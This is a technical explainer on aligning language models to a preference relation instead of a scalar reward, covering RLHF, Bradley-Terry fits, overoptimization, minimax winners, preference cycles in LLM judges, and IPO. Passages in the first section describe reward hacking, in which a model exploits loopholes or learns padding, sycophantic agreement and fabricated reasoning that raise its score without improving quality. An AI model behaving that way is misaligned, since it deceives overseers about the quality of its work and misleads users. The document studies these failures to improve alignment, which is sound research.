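# Aligning language models to a preference relation instead of a reward function

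## Preferences, policies and the game between them

Aligning a language model means adjusting it, after it has learned to predict text, to give the kind of answers people want. Nobody can fully specify what makes an answer good, but people can usually pick the better of two answers, so most methods learn from such comparisons. The usual approach uses the comparisons to build a score for each answer, called the reward, and trains the model to produce answers that score highly. A smaller family of methods uses the comparisons directly, without a score, and looks for a model that wins at least half of its comparisons against any rival. The difference matters most when preferences are circular, with people preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, because no set of scores can represent all three preferences at once.

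### How alignment from human feedback usually works

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error toward a numerical reward, which engineers traditionally wrote by hand. Hand-written rewards are prone to reward hacking, where the system finds a loophole that earns a high reward without doing the task. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces RLHF to 2011, when two groups independently proposed inferring the goal from qualitative judgments, such as which of two behaviours is better.

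For a language model the process starts with an annotator who reads a prompt $x$ and two responses, $y$ and $y'$, and marks the better one. A second network, the reward model, then learns from many such marks to assign each response a number $r(x,y)$. It normally does so through the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, in which only the difference between two rewards matters:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

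When two responses have equal rewards, each has a probability of one half of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 is preferred with probability 0.73, and one whose reward is higher by 3 is preferred with probability 0.95. Fitting the reward model means choosing $r$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The language model itself is the policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that it answers $x$ with $y$. The last step trains it against the learned reward. In the form that Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, review, up to notation, the objective is

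$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, the model before this step. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the new policy's responses, and the weight $\tau$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference policy. The exact solution multiplies each response's old probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$ and rescales. With $\tau = 0.1$, a reward lead of 1 multiplies the odds between two responses by about 22,000, so a modest error in the reward can become a large error in the policy. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method from 2023, uses the same solution formula to fit the policy directly to the comparisons without training a separate reward model, but it keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption.

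Because the reward model is only an estimate, hard optimization ends up selecting for its errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this happens. Human labels in the necessary quantity would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters learned from the labels. The experimenters then optimized policies against these learned models and tracked the gold score. It rose, peaked and fell while the learned score went on climbing, which is what they call overoptimization. Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Under best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest learned reward, the gold score followed

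$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

with constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back at its starting height at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning produced a similar hump with $\log d$ in place of the last $d$. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-$n$ formula from runs up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then checked it on runs up to $n = 60{,}000$, so it was a real prediction and not only a fit.

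More comparisons postpone the decline, but the benefit grows slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a law in which the attainable gain in gold reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence. A sensible $K$ therefore grows with $\log M$, and ten times the data supports only about 2.3 more units of divergence. The paper's experiments, with up to 300,000 comparisons, rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. They distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$ less clearly, and the two fit about equally well for the smallest reward model.

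DPO and related methods are also prone to overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning describes these methods too, when GPT-4 judges quality. The errors that optimization magnifies can be quite ordinary. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists padding, sycophantic agreement and fabricated reasoning among the things that make score and quality diverge.

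All of these curves plot a true reward, or a stand-in for one, on the vertical axis. If people's preferences contain cycles, there is no such reward to plot, so both the aim of training and its failure need another description.

### The preference relation

Start from the comparisons and assume as little as possible. For a prompt $x$, let $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$ be the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers $y$ to $y'$. The one requirement is that the two directions sum to 1:

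$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) + P(y' \succ y \mid x) = 1.$$

This property, antisymmetry, gives every response a probability of one half against itself. The margin is $m(y,y') = P(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac12$, and $y$ beats $y'$ when it is positive. Swapping the two responses flips its sign. (Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, usually defines the margin as $P(y \succ y' \mid x) - P(y' \succ y \mid x)$, which is twice as large.) A trained model or a prompted language model can take the place of the person in this definition, and "judge" refers to any of the three. The definition does not specify whose preferences $P$ ought to record.

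Bradley-Terry preferences are always transitive. If A beats B and B beats C, then A has a higher reward than C and beats it too. A general $P$ can be intransitive. Three annotators are enough to produce a cycle, even if each has a consistent ranking. If one ranks the responses A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No reward function can match these majority preferences, because it would have to satisfy $r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A)$. How often real comparison data contain such cycles is an empirical question.

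In this example, a single prompt has four possible responses. A, B and C are competent answers with different strengths. D is padded and flatters the user. Each entry in the table is the true probability that the response in the row is preferred to the one in the column.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
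| D | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response. There is none here, because A loses to C, B loses to A, C loses to B, and D loses to all three. So no response is the best, although D is the worst.

### The game and its winner

Policies can do what single responses cannot, because a policy may spread its probability. The win rate of $\pi$ against $\pi'$ is the average preference probability when each draws one response to the same prompt:

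$$P(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathbb{E}_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x),\; y' \sim \pi'(\cdot\mid x)} \big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big].$$

Imagine two players who each submit a policy, with the win rate as the payoff. The payoffs always sum to 1, so one player's gain is the other's loss. A minimax winner is a policy that does as well as possible against its worst opponent:

$$\pi^\star \in \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

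If every policy is available, the game splits into a separate game for each prompt, so it is enough to study one prompt. To find a policy's worst opponent, we only need to consider opponents that always give the same response, because the policy's win rate is an average over the opponent's responses, and an average can't be lower than its smallest term.

In the example, the minimax winner puts one third on each of A, B and C. Its win rate against A is $(0.5 + 0.3 + 0.7)/3 = 0.5$, where the three terms are the win rates of A, B and C against A. It also wins 0.5 against B and C, and 0.8 against D. Every other policy loses to at least one of A, B and C. If a policy gives D a share $d$, its margins against A, B and C (win rates minus 0.5) add up to $-0.9d$, because the contributions from the cycle cancel. At least one margin is therefore negative whenever $d$ is positive. Without D, the three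 margins add up to zero, and all of them are zero only when A, B and C have equal shares, so unequal shares make at least one margin negative. For example, a policy with half its weight on A and a quarter each on B and C wins only 0.45 against C.

A win rate of one half against every opponent is a modest guarantee. It holds only if the opponent cannot see the policy's sampled response before choosing its own. Once the policy has answered with A, an opponent who answers with C still wins seven times in ten. The guarantee is also relative to the available responses, so if they were all bad, the minimax winner would be a mixture of bad responses.

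The value of the game, the win rate that a minimax winner secures, is one half for every preference relation. It cannot be higher, because any policy scores exactly one half against a copy of itself. To see that it is not lower, call the value $v$. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 says that the order of the maximum and the minimum makes no difference when players may randomize over finitely many options. Applying the theorem, and then antisymmetry, gives

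$$v = \min_{\pi'} \max_{\pi} P(\pi \succ \pi') = \min_{\pi'} \max_{\pi} \big[1 - P(\pi' \succ \pi)\big] = 1 - \max_{\pi'} \min_{\pi} P(\pi' \succ \pi) = 1 - v,$$

and hence $v = \tfrac12$. The theorem needs the set of policies to contain mixtures of its members. Distributions over responses meet this condition, and for a restricted class of policies it is an assumption.

The same symmetry lets one policy play both sides. A minimax winner scores at least one half against every policy, so by antisymmetry no policy scores more than one half against it. If both players use it, neither can gain by changing policy, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) applies this to training. The textbook way to solve such a game is to run two learning algorithms against each other. If both start from the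 same policy, antisymmetry makes their losses identical, so they make the same update and remain identical in every later round. One learner is therefore enough, and *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) points out that memory then has to hold one large model in training instead of two.

### Measuring the distance from a minimax winner

Trained policies only approximate the minimax winner, so the theory needs a measure of the shortfall. Exploitability is one half minus the policy's win rate against its strongest competitor:

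$$\mathrm{Expl}(\pi) = \tfrac12 - \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

Exploitability is zero exactly for minimax winners and never exceeds one half. A policy that always answers A wins with probability 0.3 against its strongest competitor, which always answers C, so its exploitability is 0.2. A policy that always answers D has an exploitability of 0.3.

Many papers report the duality gap instead. In a game with two different policies, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines each player's exploitability as the value lost, relative to equilibrium, when the opponent responds optimally, and the gap as the sum of the two. When a policy plays itself, both terms are equal. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, write the gap as

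$$\mathrm{DualGap}(\pi) = \max_{\pi_1} P(\pi_1 \succ \pi) - \min_{\pi_2} P(\pi \succ \pi_2).$$

By antisymmetry the maximum equals 1 minus the minimum, so the gap is $1 - 2\min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi') = 2\,\mathrm{Expl}(\pi)$. "Always A" has a gap of 0.4 and an exploitability of 0.2, so readers comparing results across papers have to watch for the factor of two. The relation also holds when both players are subject to a KL penalty, the variant that *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) studies, provided the payoffs include the penalties. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) treats the gap as the quantity to minimize in training.

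### Where the idea comes from

The minimax winner began as an answer to a voting problem. Majority preferences can form a cycle, and any rule that picks a single candidate must then override some majority. Kreweras proposed a lottery over candidates in 1965, and Fishburn arrived at the idea independently and developed it in 1984. These lotteries are now called maximal lotteries. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) recounts this history and notes that Kreweras used only the sign of each majority margin, that is, who beats whom, while Fishburn allowed any odd function of the margins, which covers both the signs and the margins themselves.

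Using only the signs of the preferences can give a different policy from using their margins when the margins in a cycle are unequal. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.9, B beats C with 0.6, and C beats A with 0.6. Signs alone give each response a weight of one third. With margins, each response in a three-way cycle gets weight in proportion to the margin between the other two, so A and B get one sixth each and C gets two thirds. A gets a small share even though it beats B by the widest margin, because C beats A and a policy that mostly chose A would lose to one that always chose C. Work on language models uses the margins.

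Brandl and colleagues also gave a reason to want such a lottery, proving that the rule that selects it is the only one of its kind to satisfy two conditions. If two separate electorates would choose the same lottery, their union must choose it too, and adding near-copies of one candidate must not change the chances of the others. The proof worked with fractions of an electorate, and Brandl and Brandt (2026) transferred it to finite numbers of voters in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*. The winning lottery is almost always unique, and it is always unique when the number of voters is odd and each voter ranks all candidates strictly. When a Condorcet winner exists, the lottery gives that candidate probability 1.

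The problem entered machine learning through search engines, where a click on one of two rankings is more reliable than an absolute rating. In *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) studied systems that learn from such comparisons. Earlier algorithms had mostly assumed a Condorcet winner. Dudík and colleagues instead used a randomized policy that beats or ties every other policy, which they named the von Neumann winner. They proved that it exists using the minimax argument above. In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) sought the same kind of policy for sequential decisions, in cases where no underlying reward generates the preferences.

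*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024; preprint 2023) applied the game to fine-tuning language models. Its pipeline trains a preference model, which takes both responses as input and outputs the probability that one is preferred to the other, and then seeks the equilibrium of the resulting game. The motivating example is a population of three types of people, in nearly equal numbers, whose combined preferences form a cycle over three responses. The optimal policy for a Bradley-Terry reward always gives one response, and a tiny shift in the mix of people can switch it to a different one. The equilibrium gives each response close to one third of the time and changes smoothly as the mix shifts. This difference in stability follows from the arithmetic, but whether a near-even mixture serves people better than one consistent answer is a value judgment.

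### When the learned preferences are wrong

A training algorithm cannot query the true preferences at will, so it queries a learned preference model, written $\hat P$. Hosseini and colleagues therefore use separate notation for the two. The equilibrium that the algorithm approaches is that of the game defined by $\hat P$.

In the four-response example, suppose the learned model $\hat P$ is exactly right about A, B and C but wrong about D, perhaps because the annotators compared few padded answers or skimmed them. It gives D a probability of 0.6 of beating each of the others, when the true probability is 0.2. This error makes D a Condorcet winner under $\hat P$. The minimax winner then puts all its probability on D, because a policy that gives D a share $d$ beats "always D" with probability $0.5d + 0.4(1-d)$, which is below one half unless $d = 1$.

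The same policies therefore look very different under the two relations:

| Policy | Exploitability under $P$ | Exploitability under $\hat P$ |
|---|---|---|
| One third each on A, B, C | 0 | 0.1 |
| Always A | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| One quarter each on A, B, C, D | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Always D | 0.3 | 0 |

Suppose training starts from an even mixture of A, B, C and D and steadily moves probability toward D, keeping the other three equally likely. Under $\hat P$, the policy improves throughout, with its exploitability falling from 0.075 to 0 and its win rate over the starting policy rising from 0.5 to 0.575. Under $P$, its exploitability rises from 0.075 to 0.3 and its win rate falls to 0.275. The learned and true measures diverge just as they do in overoptimization, in a setting where no reward could represent the true preferences. Solver error does not cause this divergence, since a more accurate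 solver would only bring the policy closer to D.

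## Deciding whether a reward function is good enough

Keeping a scalar reward is easier because its tools are mature and a preference model needs more comparison data. Whether the reward is good enough depends on how often no reward function fits real preferences, and on what a Bradley-Terry model learns in those cases.

### What the fitted reward measures

Fix a prompt, and suppose that annotators compare pairs of responses that come independently from a distribution $\mu$. The Borda score of a response, a voting score that goes back to Jean-Charles de Borda in the 18th century, is its average win rate against these candidates:

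$$B_\mu(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mu}\big[P(y \succ z)\big].$$

With unlimited data and a free score for every response, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses exactly by Borda score. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. The fit minimizes

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y,z\sim\mu}\big[P(y\succ z)\,\log\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big],$$

and setting the derivative with respect to $r(y)$ to zero gives, for every response that $\mu$ can produce,

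$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mu}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big] = B_\mu(y).$$

The left side is the average win rate that the fitted model predicts for $y$, and the right side is the true average win rate. The fitted model therefore predicts every average correctly, even where it gets individual pairs wrong. The left side is also the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every response, so a response with a higher reward always has a higher Borda score. The proof needs a finite minimizer, which does not exist if, for instance, one response wins all its comparisons.

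When A, B and C are equally likely candidates in the running example, each has a Borda score of $(0.5+0.7+0.3)/3 = 0.5$, so all three get the same reward. The fitted model then predicts 0.5 for every pair where the true preference is 0.7 or 0.3, which removes the cycle. If D joins as a fourth equally likely candidate, A, B and C each score 0.575 and D scores 0.275. The fitted reward for D is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ lower than for the others, which exactly reproduces the true 0.8 preference for each of them over D. A, B and C still have equal rewards, so a policy trained on this reward keeps them in the same proportions as the reference policy.

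The ranking depends on how often each response appears among the candidates. If A makes up half of them and B and C a quarter each, the Borda scores become 0.55 for C, 0.5 for A and 0.45 for B, and the fitted rewards are about 0.2, 0 and −0.2. With $\tau = 0.1$, training then multiplies the odds of C over B by about 56, although the preferences have not changed. Munos and colleagues prove more generally that whenever the Bradley-Terry fit fails to match the preference for some pair, another distribution over the same responses yields different rewards. A preference model estimates each pair separately, so in the ideal case its estimates do not depend on $\mu$, though with limited data their accuracy still does.

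In practice the candidates often come from the model in training, which can make the favoured response cycle. Data from a model that mostly answers A favour C, data from one that mostly answers C favour B, and data from one that mostly answers B favour A again. Near-duplicates have the same effect as uneven sampling, since two close paraphrases of A in a pool with B and C also give A half the weight. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses in crowded regions, but it requires choosing a way to measure similarity. Exact duplicates don't change the minimax winner, but near-duplicates can.

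### Failures without a cycle

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if no pair ties, some reward function agrees with every majority preference exactly when those preferences contain no cycle. The Bradley-Terry fit need not find that function. In their example, two of five annotators rank three responses $y_1, y_2, y_3$ and the other three rank them $y_3, y_1, y_2$. The Condorcet winner is $y_3$, because it beats each rival three votes to two. But if the candidates are equally likely, $y_1$ has a Borda score of 0.63 and $y_3$ has 0.57, so the fitted reward ranks $y_1$ first. Although a majority prefers $y_3$ to $y_1$, someone might defend $y_1$ as a compromise, since everyone ranks it first or second and two people rank $y_3$ last.

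Some pipelines replace the preference probabilities with majority votes before fitting. The fitted reward then ranks responses by how many rivals each one beats, which is the Copeland rule. This would rank $y_3$ first here, but it still ties A, B and C in the running example.

Even when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right, maximizing reward can select a less preferred policy if only some policies are allowed. Munos and colleagues give three responses the rewards 0, $\log 9$ and $\log 2$, and allow only policies that choose the first twice as often as the second. A policy that mixes only the first two has an average reward of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for always giving the third. Yet the third response is preferred to the mixture with probability 50/99. Real reward models also share parameters across responses, and Halpern and colleagues review a proof that a reward linear in fixed features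 can reverse a preference that every annotator holds.

### Where cycles come from

A cycle in $P$ may come from individuals whose own preferences are cyclic, or from disagreement among people who are each consistent. Munos and colleagues give an example of the second case, with a population of three types. Type 1 prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$, type 2 prefers $y_1$ to $y_3$, and type 3 prefers $y_3$ to $y_2$. Each type is indifferent about the other pairs and picks at random. With equal numbers of each type, each of these preferences holds in the population with probability $\tfrac13 \cdot 1 + \tfrac23 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac23$, and together they form a cycle.

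If type 1 shrinks to 32.3% of the population and the others grow to 33.8% each, the reward fitted on equally likely candidates narrowly ranks $y_1$ first, while the minimax winner gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ 33.8% each and $y_3$ 32.3%. Training on the reward collapses onto $y_1$ only without the KL penalty. With $\tau = 0.1$ and a uniform reference policy, the reward-trained policy gives $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ about 37%, 30% and 33%, because the rewards differ by only about 0.01 from one rank to the next.

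The types' own preferences are not fully consistent. Type 1 is indifferent between $y_1$ and $y_3$ and between $y_3$ and $y_2$, but prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$, so no score can reproduce its preferences. The three annotators in the earlier example each have a strict ranking, but together they produce the same probabilities of two thirds.

Two thirds is the most that consistent people can produce in an even cycle. Any strict ranking of A, B and C agrees with at most two of the three preferences "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". Averaging such rankings therefore gives

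$$P(A\succ B) + P(B\succ C) + P(C\succ A) \le 2.$$

In the running example the sum is 2.1, so at least one annotator in ten must have cyclic preferences over this triple. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) applies this idea to language models, testing whether random draws from consistent rankings could explain their choices. It also tests weak stochastic transitivity, which rules out any cycle in the majority preferences but neither implies nor follows from the first condition.

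A single language model's choices can resemble those of a divided population. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) models a language model's repeated choices as a mixture of several coherent orderings, whose average can be cyclic. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) instead treats measures such as accuracy, running time and output length as voters comparing pairs of models, and finds at least one cycle in 51 of 57 subjects of the MMLU knowledge test. Because that count comes from a search over many triples, it shows that such cycles exist but gives little evidence of how frequent they are.

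### How common cycles are

Liu and colleagues derive the probability of a cycle from a model of how people rank. Each of $m \ge 3$ annotators independently draws a strict ranking of $n$ responses from the Luce model. The model gives response $i$ a weight $\lambda_i$, picks the top response with probability proportional to weight, picks the next from those that remain, and so on. If all weights stay between two fixed positive bounds, then

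$$\Pr(\text{cycle}) \ge 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}, \qquad \Pr(\text{Condorcet winner}) = \tilde\Theta\big(n^{\,1-m/\lceil m/2\rceil}\big),$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants that depend on $m$ and the bounds, and the tilde hides logarithmic factors. As the number of responses grows, a cycle becomes almost certain and a Condorcet winner becomes rare. With three annotators the chance of a Condorcet winner shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, and with many it shrinks almost like $1/n$.

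These results apply to large $n$. With three responses, Liu and colleagues find by simulation that only about 6% of the possible mixes of the six rankings are cyclic. The bounds on the weights also exclude responses that are overwhelmingly better or worse than the rest, which real pools often contain. Even when there is a cycle, it need not affect which response wins. In another of their examples, three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats them all, so the fourth is the minimax winner.

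The Luce model also limits the result. In this model, a random annotator puts response $i$ above response $j$ with probability $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\lambda_j)$. This is a Bradley-Terry model with reward $\log\lambda$, so the whole population's preferences have no cycles. Cycles appear only in the majority votes of a panel of $m$ people. They are real if the panel is the whole group whose preferences count. If the panel is a sample from a larger public, they are sampling noise, and a reward model trained on enough annotators' choices would recover the public's preferences.

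Most direct measurements of non-transitivity are of language models acting as judges. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo compare answers to the instructions of AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended tasks. Each judge saw each pair of answers twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the results. For triples of models, they calculated the percentage of instructions on which the judge's preferences were non-transitive. The main count treats preferences between 0.475 and 0.525 as ties, so A beating B, B beating C, and A tying with C counts as non-transitive. They also computed a soft deviation, which is how far each pair's observed win rate is from the rate Bradley-Terry predicts from the other two pairs. The ranges below cover four triples, from models of clearly different quality to models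 of similar quality.

| Judge | Non-transitive, with ties | Non-transitive, without ties | Soft deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% | 0.3–2.9% | 0.11–0.14 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9–22.9% | 0.3–2.0% | 0.26–0.27 |

Most of the violations in the main count thus depend on near-ties. For GPT-4-Turbo they were most frequent when the three models were similar.

Position bias, a tendency to favour the answer in a particular place, accounts for much of the remaining intransitivity. It affected over 96% of instructions when GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge. When GPT-4-Turbo judged three similar models, Xu and colleagues counted 68 violations, and in 67 of them the order of presentation changed the winner of at least one pair. The other was the only violation among the 217 instructions with stable judgments. Xu and colleagues conclude that judges also have inherently non-transitive criteria,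 but one case is weak evidence. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced the position bias but raised the number of violations to 153. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also found more intransitivity with step-by-step reasoning, but accuracy was higher too, so a judge with fewer cycles is not always better.

Those judges are old, and *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found no position bias in five language-model judges from 2026. Across 20 models, *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found that more capable models have fewer preference cycles, with a correlation of −0.67, or −0.60 after excluding the models with strong position bias. Judges still differ widely. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

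None of these figures measures human judgments. A dataset with one pair of responses per prompt cannot reveal a cycle, and *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* notes the lack of a curated dataset of intransitive human preferences. It is therefore still unknown how often human judgments of model responses form cycles.

### The case for smoothing cycles away

Noise alone can produce cycles when responses are about equally good. If a judge flips a coin for each pair among three responses, two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) notes that cycles are ubiquitous among near-equal alternatives. A reward model pools the comparisons and gives such responses nearly equal scores, which is correct if the cycle came from noise.

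Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, treat cycles as bad training data. They draw a graph of wins for each question, rank the responses within each cyclic group by number of wins, and discard the judgments that contradict this ranking. A judge trained on the remaining data, about 80% of the original, had a non-transitivity rate of 50.5%, compared with 64.3% for one trained on all the data. These rates are high because the measure counts every response in a cyclic group and treats a verdict that changes with the order in which the responses are shown as a tie, so a few ties can add many responses to a cyclic group.

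Discarding these judgments raised the judge's agreement with humans by only 0.6 percentage points, so they evidently carried little information about what people prefer. Yu and colleagues attribute non-transitivity to ambiguous or low-quality comparisons, and cite agreement between human annotators as low as 65.7%. Real disagreements within a population would also produce low agreement, and the filter cannot distinguish them from poor comparisons.

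Models that can represent cycles have so far gained little on ordinary data. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of model on the same comparisons and tested them on RewardBench 2, where a model must pick the best of several answers. Using Llama-3.1-8B as the base, Bradley-Terry scored 70.10, a model built to capture cycles scored 70.08, and a hybrid of the two scored 70.95. The cyclic part did help on data into which they had deliberately built cycles. These results suggest that a plain reward suffices where people mostly agree, but they are weak evidence about cases where people disagree, because the benchmark has known correct answers.

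Transitive preferences can still be inaccurate. A judge that always prefers the longer answer never produces a cycle, but a reward model trained on its preferences would learn its bias. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found a bias related to length in all five of its language-model judges from 2026.

### A test on response triples

To detect preference cycles, it is enough to check triples, because any longer cycle implies a cycle of three. Suppose a longer cycle begins with $y_1$ beating $y_2$ and $y_2$ beating $y_3$. If $y_3$ beats $y_1$, these three already form a cycle. Otherwise $y_1$ beats $y_3$, so dropping $y_2$ leaves a shorter cycle, and repeating this step eventually yields a cycle of three.

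1. **Sample good responses.** For a few hundred prompts, take three responses each from the current policy and its likely competitors. Leave out responses that nearly everyone rejects, because cycles among them do not affect the minimax winner.

2. **Check each judge separately.** Have every annotator compare all three pairs, and show a language-model judge both orders. Coin-flipping gives cycles in 25% of triples. If an individual's cycles disappear when the order changes or the question is repeated, the judge needs fixing before anyone changes the objective.

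3. **Measure the misfit.** Estimate the three preference probabilities over all annotators and compute
$$\ell = \log\frac{P(A\succ B)}{P(B\succ A)} + \log\frac{P(B\succ C)}{P(C\succ B)} + \log\frac{P(C\succ A)}{P(A\succ C)}.$$
Under Bradley-Terry $\ell$ is zero, and resampling whole annotators shows how much it varies by chance. In the running example it is 2.54 for A, B and C. For A, B and D it is 0.85, although A beats B and both beat D. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) explains such cases by splitting preferences into a linear and a cyclic part. An actual cycle appears only when the cyclic part dominates.

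4. **Confirm the cycles on fresh judgments.** Use the first batch to pick the suspected cycles and their direction, then collect new judgments for each pair. With 100 per pair, accept a cycle only if each of its three preferences wins at least 59. A triple without a cycle passes at most 5% of the time, and a cycle as strong as the one between A, B and C passes about 98% of the time. A cycle with probabilities of 0.55 needs about a thousand judgments per pair.

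5. **Measure what the reward costs.** Fit a reward to the first batch, take its top response in each triple, and use fresh judgments to see how badly that response loses to its strongest rival. One half minus that win rate is a lower bound on exploitability. It is 0.2 for any of A, B and C, and 0.1 in the five-annotator example, which has no cycle at all. Refitting with different weights on the candidates shows whether the top response depends on how often each one appeared.

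The reward is good enough if the losses stay below a tolerance set in advance, say 0.05. If the losses are larger, the next step is to find out why. When the preferences contain no cycle, a better-fitting reward may be enough. When confirmed cycles come from annotators who are each consistent, no single reward can match their majority preferences, so the preference relation is the better target.

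## Choosing what counts as the best policy

Even when we know which of any two responses people prefer, the best policy depends on the goal. One goal is to win as often as possible against one fixed opponent. Another is to win at least half the time against every opponent. A third is to do as well as possible against an opponent that responds after seeing the policy's answer. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and there is no KL penalty, all three goals lead to the same response. They lead to different policies when preferences form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

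### Beating a fixed opponent

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed an objective that works on preference probabilities directly. It takes a fixed opponent $\mu$, usually the policy that produced the comparison data, and a non-decreasing function $\Psi$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\,y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi(P(y\succ y'))\big] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

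If $\Psi$ is the log-odds $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$ and preferences follow Bradley-Terry, a response's average $\Psi$ value is its reward minus a constant, and the objective has the same solution as RLHF and DPO. But log-odds have no upper limit. If one response always beats another, they are infinite, and the policy gives the loser zero probability however large $\tau$ is. In a small dataset, one response can win every comparison with another by chance. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained DPO on one comparison for each pair among three responses, with results that formed a ranking. At every $\tau$ they tried, DPO converged to choosing only the top response.

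The proposed remedy is to set $\Psi(q)=q$, which gives identity preference optimization (IPO). The preference term in the objective is then the policy's win rate against $\mu$, which cannot exceed 1. If one of two responses always beats the other, and $\mu$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are both uniform, IPO gives the winning response probability $\sigma(0.5/\tau)$, which is 0.62 for $\tau=1$ and 0.993 for $\tau=0.1$.

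A response's average win rate against $\mu$ is its Borda score $B_\mu(y)$, so the solution has the familiar form

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{B_\mu(y)/\tau}.$$

IPO reaches this policy without estimating the scores. Write $g(y)=\log\big(\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)$. At the solution, $g(y)-g(y')$ equals $(B_\mu(y)-B_\mu(y'))/\tau$ for every pair, so one could find it by minimizing

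$$\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\mu}\Big[\Big(g(y)-g(y')-\frac{B_\mu(y)-B_\mu(y')}{\tau}\Big)^2\Big].$$

The data contain no Borda scores, only the result $I$ of each comparison, which is 1 if $y$ won and 0 if $y'$ did. Putting $I$ in place of $B_\mu(y)-B_\mu(y')$ changes the loss only by a constant. After expanding both squares, the only terms that could differ are the products with $g$. Because $y$ and $y'$ are independent draws from $\mu$ and the average Borda score is one half, these products agree:

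$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g(y)-g(y'))\,I\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[g(y)\,(2B_\mu(y)-1)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(g(y)-g(y'))(B_\mu(y)-B_\mu(y'))\big].$$

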